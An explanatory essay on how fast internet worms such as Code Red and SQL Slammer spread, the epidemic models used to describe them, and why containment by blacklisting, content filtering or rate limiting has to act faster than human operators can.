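# Automated Containment of Fast-Spreading Internet Worms and the Speed of Response

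## How worms spread and what counts as a response

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network without human help. The first large outbreak, the Morris worm, came in 1988. Code Red, in July 2001, took hours to reach most of its victims. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that SQL Slammer, in January 2003, infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Faster worms are possible. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) simulated a version of Slammer that starts with a complete list of its targets. The simulated worm reached 95 percent of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds.

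The number of machines infected by a worm can double every few minutes, or even every few seconds. The worm keeps copying itself while people notice the outbreak, work out what it is and agree on a remedy. A program can act sooner, but it follows a rule that somebody wrote beforehand, and the rule may be wrong. The same difficulty has since arisen with AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and act through software tools, because they can also act faster than the people in charge of them can respond.

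### The worm cycle

A running copy of a worm looks for another machine and exploits a flaw in that machine's software to run a new copy there. Both copies then continue the search. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) classifies worms by how they carry out these steps. Worms very commonly find targets by scanning, which means trying many network addresses, in order or at random. Most of these attempts fail. A worm that carries a list of targets, or reads addresses off the machine it has just infected, wastes fewer attempts and can spread faster.

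Speed also depends on what starts each new copy. An email worm may sit in an inbox for days until somebody opens the attachment. A worm that attacks an always-on service, such as a web server, starts running as soon as it arrives, and all the fastest worms work this way. A worm may also carry a payload, which is code that does something besides spreading, but many worms had no working payload and did their damage only through the traffic they generated.

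A patch is a change to installed software that corrects a flaw or adds a function. Once a machine has the patch for a flaw, the worm can no longer get in through that flaw. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, give some ordinary reasons why a machine may lack a patch. The vendor may need days, weeks or months to finish it, or may have stopped supporting the product. The owner may have to test the patch first, or wait for a scheduled hour when the machine can go offline.

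Some basic networking helps explain why some worms scan much faster than others. Every machine on the Internet has a numerical address, and the addressing scheme these worms scanned has 2^32 addresses, about 4.3 billion. A message carries a port number, which identifies the service it is meant for; web servers normally use port 80. Most services exchange messages under one of two sets of rules. Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* sets out the rules for a reliable connection, in which the sender first asks the other machine to open the connection and waits for its reply. Postel's (1980) *User Datagram Protocol* specifies a simpler method, UDP, in which a program just sends its message, with no guarantee that it arrives.

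A worm that scans over TCP in the usual way spends most of its time waiting for replies, many of which never come. If the worm fits into a single UDP packet, it does not have to wait for replies and can send copies as fast as the machine's connection allows. Moore and colleagues attribute most of Slammer's advantage over Code Red to this difference.

### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Epidemiologists have long used a simple model, called the susceptible-infected model, for diseases that spread by random contact and from which nobody recovers. After Code Red, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) applied it to worms in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, as did Moore, Shannon and colleagues in *Internet Quarantine*. Every vulnerable machine in the model is either susceptible or infected.

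Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and i the fraction of them that the worm has infected. Each infected machine reaches β vulnerable machines per unit of time. This β is the contact rate. Some of the machines it reaches already have the worm, so only a share 1 − i of these contacts produce a new infection. In a short time dt the Ni infected machines therefore add Ni × β(1 − i) × dt to their number, and dividing by N gives

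di/dt = βi(1 − i).

The solution is

i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T))),

where T is the moment at which half the vulnerable machines have the worm. Plotted against time, this is an S-shaped curve. Early on, 1 − i is close to 1 and the infection grows exponentially. Growth is steepest at the halfway point and then slackens, since more and more probes land on machines that already have the worm.

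For a worm that picks addresses at random, β follows from two quantities that an observer can estimate. If an infected machine probes r addresses a second, and N of the 2^32 addresses belong to vulnerable machines, then

β = rN/2^32.

A worm's contact rate, β, doubles if it scans twice as fast or if twice as many machines have the flaw it exploits. Early in the outbreak, the number of infected machines grows as e^(βt), so it doubles every ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β.

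A hypothetical worm shows what these formulas mean for a defender. Suppose 430,000 machines share a flaw, about one in every 10,000 addresses, and each infected machine probes 100 addresses a second. An infected machine then finds a vulnerable one every 100 seconds on average, so β is 0.01 per second and the doubling time is about 69 seconds. The outbreak starts from one machine and spreads unhindered until a delay R has passed.

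| Delay R | Machines infected by then | Share of the vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 | under 0.01% |
| 10 minutes | 400 | 0.1% |
| 15 minutes | 8,000 | 2% |
| 20 minutes | 118,000 | 27% |
| 25 minutes | 380,000 | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 427,000 | 99% |

Responding five minutes sooner at the start of this outbreak spares a few hundred machines, while delaying the response from the fifteenth minute to the twentieth lets the worm infect another 110,000. Apart from population size, the results depend only on the product of β and R, so a worm that probed ten times as fast would reach the same infection counts in three minutes instead of thirty.

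The model assumes that every infected machine scans at the same speed, and it leaves out firewalls and any patching during the outbreak. Even so, Staniford and colleagues used it to get a reasonable first fit to the probes that one organisation recorded during Code Red. Some worms are more likely to scan addresses close to the machine they are on, where there are often other vulnerable machines, and Moore and colleagues account for this simply by raising β.

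Chance is the more serious omission for anyone designing a defence. An outbreak that begins on one machine may hit several victims with its first probes or none for a long while, and this early luck affects how far the worm has spread at any later time. In 100 simulated runs of a worm like Code Red, Moore and colleagues found that the worm infected an average of 55 percent of vulnerable machines within four hours, but that a defender who wanted to be prepared for 95 outbreaks in 100 had to plan for 80 percent. They concluded that a defence built for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

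### Prevention, treatment and containment

Prevention reduces the number of vulnerable machines before any worm appears, through better software, more varied software and early patching. In the model, this lowers N and therefore β. Once a worm has appeared, treatment removes it from infected machines and closes the flaw. Moore and colleagues expected little from treatment during a fast outbreak, because people need days to write and test a patch. Containment blocks or slows contact between infected and uninfected machines without fixing the flaw. They thought containment was the most promising of the three because it might be fully automated, since recognising a worm's traffic is much easier than understanding the flaw and writing a patch.

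Methods of containing a worm include address blacklisting and content filtering, which fail in different ways. Address blacklisting drops all traffic from machines that a detector has identified as infected. It needs no knowledge of the worm, but the list must grow with every new infection, and a false positive (a containment action against something harmless) cuts off a healthy machine. Content filtering drops all traffic that matches a known pattern of the worm, from any sender. A person or program must first find a pattern that matches every copy of the worm and nothing else. Moore and colleagues considered mistakes unlikely with a well-chosen pattern, but a badly chosen one would block legitimate traffic wherever the filter was in use, rather than cutting off a single machine.

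Rate limiting slows a machine's traffic, usually its connections to new addresses, without cutting it off. If an uninfected machine is limited by mistake, its user may hardly notice, but the same limit may badly disrupt a busy server that deals with many new addresses.

For each of these methods, the model takes one number from the defender, the reaction time R. Moore and colleagues include in R the time to detect the malicious activity, to warn everyone taking part in the defence, and to put the block into effect once the warning has arrived. Even with a detector that fires within a second, R is longer than a second if the alert then waits for an administrator, or if a hundred network operators each have to decide whether to act on it.

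### The epidemic threshold

How short must R be? For blacklisting there is a definite answer. Suppose that every machine enforces the blacklist, and that each infected machine goes onto it a time R after its own infection. In that time it sends rR probes. Each finds a vulnerable machine with probability N/2^32, and early in the outbreak nearly all of those are still uninfected. Before the block, then, the machine infects about

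rR × N/2^32 = βR

others. Each of them infects about βR more before its own block, so the generations that descend from one infected machine have the sizes βR, (βR)², (βR)³ and so on. If βR is below 1 they shrink and the outbreak dies out, after infecting 1/(1 − βR) machines on average for every one it began with. If βR is above 1 they grow. The dividing point, βR = 1, is the epidemic threshold. Put as a time, the blacklist has to catch an infected machine within 1/β, which is how long that machine needs on average to find its first victim.

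For the invented worm, the limit on the blacklist's delay is 100 seconds. A blacklist that acts after 50 seconds holds the outbreak to an average of two machines, and one that acts after 90 seconds holds it to ten. Beyond the limit, the blacklist quickly becomes less effective. Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues (2006), in *Efficient quarantining of scanning worms*, give an equation for the growth that remains above the threshold. With a delay of 200 seconds, twice the limit, it gives a doubling time of 87 seconds, compared with 69 seconds with no defence.

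Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, reached the same threshold by counting scans instead of seconds. They proved that a randomly scanning worm is certain to die out if and only if no infected machine makes more than 2^32/N scans before its removal, where N is the number of vulnerable machines. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, the limit is 11,930 scans. The limit is the same for slow and fast worms, so a defender who can cap the total number of new addresses a machine contacts doesn't need to know how fast the worm scans, or even that a worm is present.

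Staying below the threshold does not guarantee a small outbreak. Sellke and colleagues calculated that an outbreak starting with ten infected machines and a cap of 10,000 scans would reach an average of 58 infections in total, with a standard deviation of 45. One of their simulated outbreaks reached about 300 infections before it died out.

Every copy of the worm carries the same pattern, so a content filter can block them all at once, including copies on machines that no detector has found. The response delay, R, is counted once, from the first infection. Under blacklisting, each new victim must be detected separately, and the delay is counted from that machine's own infection. With a content filter, the worm grows unhindered for a time R and then stops, whether or not R is below some threshold. The table above therefore also shows the infections that a content filter would leave at each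 delay.

Content filtering gives the defender much more time than blacklisting. To hold the hypothetical worm to 1 percent of the vulnerable machines, a content filter can take about 14 minutes to respond, while a blacklist has to respond within roughly 100 seconds. Finding the pattern uses up some of that extra time, because it takes longer than noticing that a machine is scanning. The advantage also depends on every copy of the worm looking the same. If each copy rewrites its own code to be unique, the defender needs a new pattern for every infected machine, and Moore and colleagues point out that content filtering then does no better than blacklisting.

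Rate limiting lowers r and therefore β. Used alone, it stretches the infection curve over a longer time without changing its shape. Combined with a block, it allows more time to respond. If a limiter cuts each infected machine to a tenth of its scanning speed from the start, the time limit for blacklisting in the invented worm example rises from 100 seconds to 1,000.

A strong enough limit can even bring an outbreak back within human reach. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, consider a company network of 65,536 addresses with 256 vulnerable machines, and a worm that aims half of its scans at that network. If the defences let through one scan a second from each infected machine, they expect the number of infections to double about every 8.5 minutes and the worm to take the whole company in under two hours. At one scan a minute the doubling time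 becomes 8.5 hours, which they judged slow enough for people to notice and step in. (They take 1/β as the doubling time; ln 2/β gives about six minutes and six hours.)

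## Code Red, July 2001: an outbreak measured in hours

Code Red spread slowly enough for administrators to notice and begin blocking it on the day of the outbreak. It still infected about 359,000 machines, and it stopped spreading that night mainly because its author had programmed it to.

### The outbreak of 19 July

The worm attacked Microsoft's web server software, Internet Information Services (IIS). On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye published details of a buffer overflow in IIS. An overlong request could spill into another part of memory and make the server run the sender's code. Microsoft released a patch eight days later.

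A first version of the worm appeared on 12 July and spread poorly. Every copy started its random number generator from the same fixed number, so all the copies tried the same addresses in the same order, and most of those machines were already infected or not vulnerable. Two eEye researchers analyzed the worm overnight on 13 July and named it after the soft drink they drank while working. At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, 23 days after the patch became available, a second version began to spread. It was nearly identical to the first, but each copy started its generator from a different number.

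In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown followed the outbreak mainly from a block of almost unused addresses at the University of California, San Diego, which makes up 1/256 of the whole address space. There is little reason to contact an unused address, so they counted a machine as infected if it sent at least two probes to such addresses on port 80. They found 359,104 infected addresses in less than 14 hours. At the peak, around 16:30 UTC, the worm infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute.

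A logistic curve with a contact rate of 1.6 per hour and a midpoint at 16:00 fits the worm's growth reasonably well. On that curve, it had infected about 600 machines by noon, 14,000 by 14:00 and 180,000 by 16:00. An administrator who first heard of the worm at 14:00 had two hours before it reached half of the machines it would eventually infect.

Many of the infected machines had no administrator. Most of those that Moore and colleagues could classify were on home or small-business connections. The number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Production web servers would not follow this daily pattern, and the researchers suspected that the machines behind it were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

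The worm existed only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it, but the flaw remained and the next probe could reinfect the machine. The worm infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch. Moore and Shannon (2001) noted in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that it had even infected Microsoft's Windows update site. Some printers, routers and DSL modems could not be infected but crashed or restarted when they received the worm's request.

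### How fast it doubled

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red's doubling time as about 37 minutes, but the fitted growth curves imply a shorter one. Staniford and colleagues fitted a contact rate (β) of 1.8 per hour to the hourly probes that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. The doubling time is ln 2/β, so their rate gives 23 minutes, and the rate of 1.6 per hour from the San Diego data gives 26 minutes.

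The 37-minute doubling time is almost certainly 1/β, the average time an infected machine takes to infect its first victim, which is 37.5 minutes at a rate of 1.6 per hour. Moore and colleagues do not show the calculation for Code Red, but they convert Slammer's seven infections a minute into 8.5 seconds in the same way. New victims start infecting others before that time is up, so the outbreak grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 37 minutes and doubles in about 25.

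Both fitted rates are about half what the formula β = rN/2^32 gives for 360,000 machines each sending 11 probes a second, the probe rate Moore, Shannon and Brown observed. Machines that were switched off for part of the day may explain some of the gap.

### The built-in dates

Code Red's behavior depended on the date set on each infected machine. It spread from the 1st to the 19th of the month, flooded a White House web address with traffic from the 20th to about the 27th, and then became dormant. At midnight UTC on 19 July, most copies stopped searching for new machines to infect.

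The flood did little harm. The worm's author had aimed it at a numerical address instead of the site's name, so the White House could avoid it by changing the number. Rhodes (2001), chief technologist of the US General Accounting Office, listed other disruption in his testimony to Congress, *Information Security*: the Defense Department briefly shut down its public websites, and an infected Treasury agency disconnected itself from the Internet.

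Tests showed that a dormant copy would not reactivate. However, some machines had the wrong date, and according to Staniford and colleagues these kept the worm active until 1 August, when the date allowed it to spread again. By midnight that day, Moore, Shannon and Brown had counted about 275,000 infected addresses. The worm spread much more slowly this time. Staniford and colleagues fitted a contact rate of 0.7 per hour, which means a doubling time of about an hour, and inferred that the number of vulnerable machines was less than 40 percent of what it had been in the first outbreak.

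### Warnings and blocks

In 2001 people identified new worms mostly through informal discussion on a few mailing lists, which took hours at best. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University worked with government agencies to warn the public. It emailed its advisory, *"Code Red" Worm Exploiting Buffer Overflow In IIS Indexing Service DLL* (2001), at 23:14 UTC on 19 July, thirteen hours after the second version began to spread and 46 minutes before the programmed stop. The advisory reported up to 225,000 affected machines. Another CERT/CC notice of the same date, probably an earlier one, reported just over 13,000.

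Government warnings were generally slow. Rhodes blamed a shortage of skilled staff and the lack of any national arrangement for gathering information about attacks. He also cited the need to avoid raising the alarm over insignificant incidents; faster warnings would have had to go out on less evidence.

Administrators who knew about the worm could block it in several ways, all of which they set up by hand on existing equipment. Blocking incoming traffic on port 80 protected the web servers behind the block but also shut out their ordinary visitors. Blocking an infected machine's outgoing traffic on port 80 stopped it from infecting others, though it could then no longer reach most websites. Some Internet providers temporarily blocked the port in both directions and contacted customers whose machines were spreading the worm.

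Cisco routers offered a more selective method, a form of content filtering called Network Based Application Recognition. The router searched each connection for a given piece of text and dropped the connections that contained it. A site could therefore block Code Red by filtering on the text of the worm's request, and still keep its pages open to the public. But a person had to supply the pattern and switch on the filter.

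Moore and colleagues judged in *Internet Quarantine* that these blocks gave limited protection to parts of the Internet and did not halt the worm. Each block protected only the machines behind it, and infected machines elsewhere could keep probing every unprotected server. Each also required an operator to hear about the worm and decide to act. The San Diego campus acted fairly quickly, installing a router filter at 16:30 UTC to relieve congestion. This was six and a half hours into the outbreak, and by then the worm had already infected about two thirds of its victims, according to the fitted curve. The filter also cut off the researchers' main record of the worm's traffic for the rest of the day.

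The first Code Red outbreak was over in 14 hours. In *Quantitative Network Security Analysis*, Moore, Voelker and Savage (2002) concluded from the Code Red measurements that administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours.

Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, gave the human response more credit. The number of probes fell during the last hours of 19 July, which cannot happen in a model where infected machines stay infected and scan at a constant rate. More than 150,000 infected machines had also gone quiet before midnight. They therefore let people remove machines from the outbreak, both infected and merely vulnerable ones, and let the contact rate fall as the worm's traffic clogged routers. In this model the number of machines actively spreading the worm obeys

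dI/dt = β(t)SI − γI,

where S is the number still vulnerable, I the number spreading the worm, and γ the rate at which people clean or disconnect infected machines. (Here β(t) is the rate per pair of machines, so it corresponds to the earlier β divided by N.) The outbreak shrinks once β(t)S drops below γ. By their estimate the worm had reached only about 60 percent of the vulnerable machines by 19:00 UTC, whereas Staniford and colleagues thought it had found the bulk of them a few hours before midnight.

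The falling probe counts are good evidence that something besides a shortage of victims was slowing the worm. The 60 percent figure is less certain, because Zou and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match the observed curve. Alert owners may not account for all of the 150,000 either. Moore, Shannon and Brown found that most infected machines went quiet in the last hour before midnight and attributed this to the programmed stop, so some of those machines may have stopped early because their clocks were fast. Either way, the response took effect after the worm had done most of its spreading.

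### Repair

From 24 July to 28 August, Moore, Shannon and Brown tested a random 10,000 of the originally infected addresses each day to see whether the machines there were patched. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines grew by an average of 1.5 percent a day, despite heavy news coverage and a known date for the worm's return. The patched share rose quickly only when the worm returned, from 32 to 64 percent. It took sixteen days for most machines to be fixed, and thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks. On 14 August, the patched share was 66 percent in Britain and 13 percent in China. The researchers blamed the gap partly on poor communication with countries where English is not the main language.

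The survey's figure of 32 percent is hard to reconcile with the worm's slow growth on 1 August, which suggested that more than 60 percent of the vulnerable machines could no longer be infected. But the survey only checked for patches on machines that answered, while the worm's growth also slows when machines are disconnected, switched off or behind a filter. Blocks that came too late for the first outbreak may therefore have helped to slow the second.

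On 4 August an unrelated worm, Code Red II, began exploiting the same flaw. It sent seven out of eight probes to addresses numerically close to its host's. Such a worm can spread quickly inside a company's network once one copy gets past the firewall, and a block at the edge of the network does not stop that internal spread. Code Red II also left a back door through which an attacker could take control of the machine, so a restart and a patch were no longer enough to clean it.

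### Predictions of faster worms

Staniford and colleagues thought a worm could spread much faster than Code Red. They pointed out that a worm spends much of its time infecting its first 10,000 or so machines, and that random scanning becomes wasteful later, when copies keep probing the same addresses. An attacker could shorten the first stage by listing likely victims in advance, and reduce the repeated probing by having the copies divide the address space.

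"How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" simulated worms spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines. A worm like Code Red, sending 10 probes a second, took about five and a half hours to infect half of them. At 100 probes a second, a worm infected nearly all of them in under an hour. Adding a starting list of 10,000 addresses and coordinated scanning cut that to roughly 15 minutes. The paper called this fastest version a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about fifteen minutes of fame.

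A "flash" worm would carry or fetch a list of nearly every possible target, so it would hardly need to search. Staniford and colleagues estimated that such a worm could infect three million vulnerable servers in under thirty seconds. If each copy infects ten others, seven generations are enough to reach them all, and sending ten copies of a small worm over a home DSL line takes about three seconds.

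These estimates were for worms that nobody had released. The simulator let every machine reach every other, and the paper described congestion caused by the worm itself as difficult to analyse. Its general warning held up well. Within months, Slammer infected most of its victims in ten minutes using only random scanning.

"How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" also describes a worm that would be slower but harder to catch. It would wait for people to visit an infected server or exchange files, and spread through those ordinary connections. A detector that looks for unusual scanning would miss it, so a fast response would be of little use until somebody found another way to recognise the worm.

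### A disease-control centre for computers

Staniford and colleagues proposed a counterpart to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for Internet worms. The centre would identify outbreaks, analyse new worms and help to fight them. Between outbreaks it would watch for newly popular software that a worm might exploit, develop detectors for it, and support research into programs that are harder to attack. It would keep experts on call and have close links abroad, so that specialists in Europe or Asia would be awake to respond to a worm released in the middle of the American night.

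Experts on call would still be too slow for the worst cases. "How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" argued that people communicating with each other could not identify a flash worm, and probably not a Warhol worm, before it had infected nearly everything. To respond to these worms, the centre would need automatic sensors across the Internet and programs at many sites that could receive a description of the worm and block it.

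Staniford and colleagues called the policy questions daunting. Somebody would have to decide who controlled the blocking programs, which networks had to run them, and who was liable when they damaged legitimate traffic. No existing institution had the authority to install such a system across the Internet.

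## SQL Slammer, January 2003: most victims infected within ten minutes

SQL Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 (Friday evening in California). It attacked Microsoft's database program SQL Server 2000 and the Microsoft Desktop Engine (MSDE), a version that other companies built into their products. Like Code Red, the worm tried random addresses, but it did so far faster. It had no payload and used none of the shortcuts that Staniford and colleagues had described, such as a starting list of targets.

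### One packet for each attempt

SQL Server answered short queries on UDP port 1434 from programs looking for a database. An overlong query could cause a buffer overflow like the one Code Red had exploited. Slammer's code was 376 bytes long and, with headers, fit in a single 404-byte UDP packet, about a tenth the size of Code Red. The same packet both probed for a vulnerable server and infected it.

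Code Red's TCP searches spent most of their time waiting for replies. It ran many of them in parallel, but an operating system can run only so many at once. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, puts Code Red's speed at about six probes a second from each machine. Slammer had no reply to wait for, so it picked an address, sent the packet and picked another, in a loop so short that usually only the network connection's capacity limited its speed. The paper calculates that a connection with a one-megabit-per-second upload speed could carry 280 probes a second, and a 100-megabit connection 28,000. The fastest infected machine that Moore and colleagues observed directly sent 26,000 a second, and the average early in the outbreak was about 4,000.

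Researchers who analyzed Slammer did not think its speed depended on UDP. A small TCP worm could send its connection requests at full speed and handle the replies separately, although it would be harder to write. They also warned that software with few users was no longer safe from scanning worms. They estimated that if only 20,000 machines on the Internet had had the flaw Slammer exploited, a similar worm could have infected them in under an hour.

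### How fast it spread

As with Code Red, researchers tracked Slammer by recording the probes that reached unused addresses. The best early record came from a network at the University of Wisconsin, where a fault interrupted the data after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second, during the first minute. They gave Code Red's doubling time as about 37 minutes, though the growth curves fitted to its spread imply about 25. After roughly three minutes, Slammer's copies were sending more than 55 million probes a second, and within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines.

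The formula for the contact rate gives nearly the same speed. With 4,000 probes a second from each infected machine and 75,000 vulnerable machines,

β = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.07 per second,

and the doubling time, ln 2/β, is about 10 seconds. The measured growth was slightly faster, but 75,000 is a minimum, and 88,000 vulnerable machines would give 8.5 seconds exactly.

This calculation also casts doubt on Moore and colleagues' conversion of seven infections a minute into a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Seven infections a minute would mean a doubling time of about six seconds, which would require about 125,000 vulnerable machines at 4,000 probes a second. More probably, the doubling time was 8.5 seconds and seven is the number of doublings in a minute.

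Nobody knows exactly how many machines Slammer infected. The monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but a mistake by the worm's author hid others. Each copy calculated its next target x′ from the previous one, x, by a standard rule,

x′ = (214013x + b) mod 2^32,

and the author got the constant b wrong. As a result, two bits of the address never changed, so each copy could reach at most a quarter of the Internet. The copies started from different numbers and covered the whole Internet between them, but many never probed a monitored address. The security company Internet Security Systems estimated 247,000 infections. Address blacklisting would have suffered from the same problem, since sensors in a few places could not have compiled a full list of infected machines.

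The 90 percent figure is also an estimate, which Moore and colleagues inferred from the total probe rate. It looks conservative, because random probing at 55 million probes a second reaches 90 percent of all IPv4 addresses in about three minutes. At that rate, the worm took only 78 seconds to send as many probes as there are addresses.

Congestion slowed the worm considerably. If 75,000 machines had each kept up 4,000 probes a second, the total would have been 300 million a second, more than five times the peak the monitors recorded. Infected machines at the same site had to share its connection, so later infections there added few probes, and some networks failed altogether. Without congestion, a worm that started on one machine and doubled every 8.5 seconds would have reached 90 percent of its victims in under three minutes.

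### Cash machines, flights and emergency calls

A few infected servers could send more traffic than their site's Internet connection could carry, which cut off everyone else there. Routers and switches also crashed, probably because the flood of packets to so many new addresses exhausted their memory or processors. Most of the large backbone networks, which carry traffic between smaller ones, stayed up.

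The damage spread to services that many people had assumed were separate from the Internet. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that almost 13,000 Bank of America cash machines could not process transactions for most of Saturday. Continental Airlines cancelled and delayed flights because the attack had overwhelmed its online ticketing and electronic check-in. CBS News' *Internet Worm Keeps Striking* reported that emergency dispatchers for two police departments and at least 14 fire departments outside Seattle worked with pencil and paper for hours because their data-entry terminals had failed. Dacey (2003), of the US General Accounting Office, told Congress that the worm had also entered a nuclear power plant's network and disrupted two important systems.

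Howard Schmidt, a White House adviser, said early reports suggested that private cash-machine networks overlapped with parts of the public Internet. Congestion could therefore take a bank's cash machines offline even if the worm never infected them.

### The first three hours of the response

One of the fastest human responses on record came about twenty minutes after Slammer began spreading. Greg Bell, a network engineer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to check his email from home that Friday evening, at around 05:50 UTC. He could not connect to the laboratory over the Internet, so he dialled in by telephone, saw the flood of traffic at the border router and blocked the port. LBNL's *Lab Quickly Clamps Down on Slammer Worm* (2003) credits Bell with preventing further infections; only about a dozen of the laboratory's machines caught the worm. But by 05:50 Slammer had already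 probed nearly every address on the Internet. There were probably so few infections mainly because the laboratory routinely scanned for unpatched machines, which one of its security staff also gave as a reason. Bell's block did stop the infected machines from attacking other sites.

Elsewhere, operators were still trying to work out what was happening. Someone signing as hc (2003) asked on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list about routing problems at a large provider. At 06:04 Alex Rubenstein of Net Access replied that nearly half of his company's ports were in alarm, and he did not yet know why. Another operator could no longer log in to an overloaded router. Someone replying at 06:19 in the thread *Level3 routing issues?* (2003) identified the traffic as UDP port 1434.

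The first message to call it a new worm followed at 06:32, an hour after the outbreak began. At 07:03 Ashdown (2003), in *New worm / port 1434?*, advised blocking port 1434 in both directions. Eight minutes later Bacarella (2003), in *MS SQL WORM IS DESTROYING INTERNET BLOCK PORT 1434!*, urged every administrator with router access to do the same. At 07:19 Tancsa (2003), in *New worm / port 1434?*, was still asking whether SQL Server was the target, since it normally used port 1433. Leber (2003), in *New worm / port 1434?*, reported that the provider Hurricane Electric had blocked port 1434 by 08:12.

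Moore and colleagues wrote that many sites began filtering within an hour. Weaver and colleagues, in their slides on the worm, dated the substantial response to two or three hours after the start. The mailing-list messages fit the later time better, although an operator could block a port without telling anyone. In both accounts, the filters came after nearly all the infections.

The filters relieved the networks. Providers normally resist filtering their customers' traffic because they see their job as delivering packets, but APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) reports that many big networks made an exception. On Monday, a message in *Is it time to block all Microsoft protocols in the core?* (2003) said that most of the remaining infected machines were still sending at full speed, but the core networks were dropping their packets. By then, CBS News had reported that the congestion had almost completely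 cleared.

### An easy worm to filter

Slammer's packets were all the same length and went to the same port, so ordinary routers could identify them. *11-25-03 DDoS Juniper Filter* (Rosenthal, 2003) gives a rule that drops only 404-byte UDP packets addressed to port 1434. Many operators blocked the whole port instead. This caused little disruption, because few important services used port 1434 across the Internet.

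Network operators would have faced a much harder choice if the worm had attacked a busier port. Blocking port 80, as some operators had done during Code Red, cuts visitors off from websites. Blocking port 53 stops the lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address, which most programs need to find a server. Moore and colleagues thought that blocking either port could do more harm than the worm.

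Even the block on port 1434 dropped harmless traffic. A program that sends a request picks a port number for the reply, often more or less at random, and if it picks 1434 the filter drops the reply. On the day of the outbreak, Bellovin (2003), in *is udp port 1434 now useless?*, predicted that programs would fail at random if operators left their filters in place. Many did. Kristoff (2005), in *Blocking port udp/tcp 1433/1434*, posted a log of a filter dropping replies from web and name servers. *Ops* (2010) describes a 2010 test that sent lookups from port 1434 to the name servers of American universities and colleges. About 11 percent of the servers did not respond, and more than a third of those also filtered TCP traffic on port 1434, although Slammer used only UDP.

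Operators had some reason to keep the filters. Lewis (2005), in *Blocking port udp/tcp 1433/1434*, reported that the worm quickly infected a customer's machine when his company accidentally removed its filter. A few weeks after the outbreak, Simpson, in *M$SQL cleanup incentives*, complained that the infection rate had not fallen and that some operators had removed their filters and then restored them.

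These reports qualify the claim by Moore and colleagues that filtering did nothing to limit the worm's spread. The claim was true of the first morning, when few vulnerable machines were left to protect. Later, the filters protected machines that owners had just connected or had restarted without patching. Restarting a server removed Slammer, as it had Code Red, but did not fix the flaw. *FrankenPatch* (Berinato, 2003) describes a spike in infections when Internet providers reopened the port after about ten days.

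### Six months with a patch

Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 24 July 2002, 185 days before the outbreak. Every machine with a working copy of the patch was immune. Dacey listed Slammer among the worms whose damage owners could have prevented by patching, and the media reported that Slammer had infected Microsoft's own systems.

Berinato thought it unfair to blame the owners. Installing the patch meant moving files by hand and changing system settings, and many administrators were afraid of breaking a database their business depended on. Some hospitals and banks tested every change for weeks or waited for the vendor to certify it. On 30 October Microsoft released an unrelated repair for SQL Server that contained an old copy of the vulnerable file, so installing it could undo the security patch. Microsoft (2002) told administrators who had already patched to answer "no" if the later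 repair asked to overwrite files.

Other owners did not know they had anything to patch, because about 130 products from other companies contained MSDE, which ran in the background. Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, had patched its SQL Servers and still had an outbreak through MSDE. When the worm struck, Microsoft at first advised customers to install a large update it had released only days earlier, but the update broke at least one accounting program.

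### The case for automatic defences

Moore and colleagues concluded from Slammer that worm defences had to be automatic, because no administrator could respond fast enough. The growth rate supports this conclusion. If the worm started from one machine and doubled every 8.5 seconds, a content filter would have had to be in place everywhere within about 80 seconds to hold it to 1 percent of the vulnerable machines. A blacklist would have had to block each infected machine within about 12 seconds of infection. Weaver and colleagues estimated that defenders had 30 seconds to a minute to act. Bell, who was already at his computer and needed nobody's permission, took about twenty minutes.

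Wider use of the existing patch would have spared many machines, but it would not have given people enough time to protect the rest. If owners had patched 90% of the 75,000 vulnerable machines, the contact rate would have fallen tenfold and the worm would have doubled every 85 seconds. It would still have infected most of the remaining 7,500 machines within about 25 minutes. To stretch the doubling time to an hour, owners would have had to patch all but about 180 machines. Patches also help only against flaws that the vendor already knows about.

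The success of the filters that operators installed by hand is a stronger objection. Slammer did its harm by sending traffic, and the harm stopped once filters blocked that traffic. Operators who acted hours late could therefore still restore service, though they prevented almost no infections. A slow response to this kind of damage lets it last longer but can still end it. A worm that erased each victim's disk on arrival would have done nearly all its damage before the first filter went up.

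Moore and colleagues also worried about a worm that would stop sending copies of itself once it had spread. Slammer was easy to notice because its copies never stopped sending. If they had stopped after ten minutes, people might have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and many owners of infected machines might never have found out. The worm's author would have had more than 75,000 compromised machines to use later.

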